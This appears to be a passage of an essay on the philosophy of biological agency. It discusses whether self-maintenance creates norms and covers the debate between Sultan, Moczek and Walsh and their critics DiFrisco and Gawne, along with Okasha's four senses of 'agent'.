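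Some agents do things that don't help them survive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a person on hunger strike may choose to die. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues list five properties of agency, including both the drive to maintain oneself and self-initiated, even self-destructive, activity.

Barandiaran and colleagues can accommodate much of this, because the network that maintains itself need not be a metabolism. It can be a habit or a pattern of activity in a brain, and they explicitly say that life is not necessary for agency. A hunger striker might then be sustaining a political identity while harming their body. But if any self-sustaining habit can supply a norm, it is harder to tell which norm a person is following at a given moment, and we may again need an observer to decide.

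Philosophers also disagree about whether maintaining oneself creates norms at all. A bacterium will die without food, but so will a flame without oxygen, and hardly anyone concludes that the flame ought to have oxygen. In a 2024 review, the philosopher Moss raises a related problem for Virenque and Mossio's theory that an organism's goal is the continued existence of its own organisation. Organisms also adapt by changing their organisation, as when a caterpillar breaks down much of its body to become a butterfly, so something must determine which changes count as continuing and which as failing. Virenque and Mossio reply that the organism promotes a more fundamental identity. Moss thinks this merely stipulates an answer, because they have not shown how an organisation that maintains itself can also turn itself into a different one.

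Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether they need the concept of agency. In 2022, Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined it as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating itself in response to its conditions. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne replied in 2025 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". They argue that it either renames what biologists already study or adds a mysterious power that explains nothing. In *Is Life Just Different?*, a July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay on the dispute, Sultan responds that she means physical processes that don't involve conscious desire or intention. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell accepts that the concept still needs a proper theory.

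Part of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Moss describes four meanings of agency that the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes: doing something instead of undergoing it, having intentions, responding flexibly to one's surroundings, and maximising some benefit. A thermostat is an agent in the third sense. Okasha finds that none of the four captures autonomy, which seems to set organisms apart. The sociologist Andrew Pickering, whom Moss also discusses, sees agency throughout nature. On his view, the soap bubble would be an agent too, so it would no longer be a counterexample.

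DiFrisco, by contrast, thinks the term "agent" comes from the way people talk about beliefs, intentions and deliberation, and that applying it to all life suggests that every living thing has a hidden self-awareness. If he is right, bacteria maintain themselves but are not agents. Biehl's argument allows for this, but self-maintenance could then no longer separate agents from mere things, because bacteria and humans both maintain themselves.
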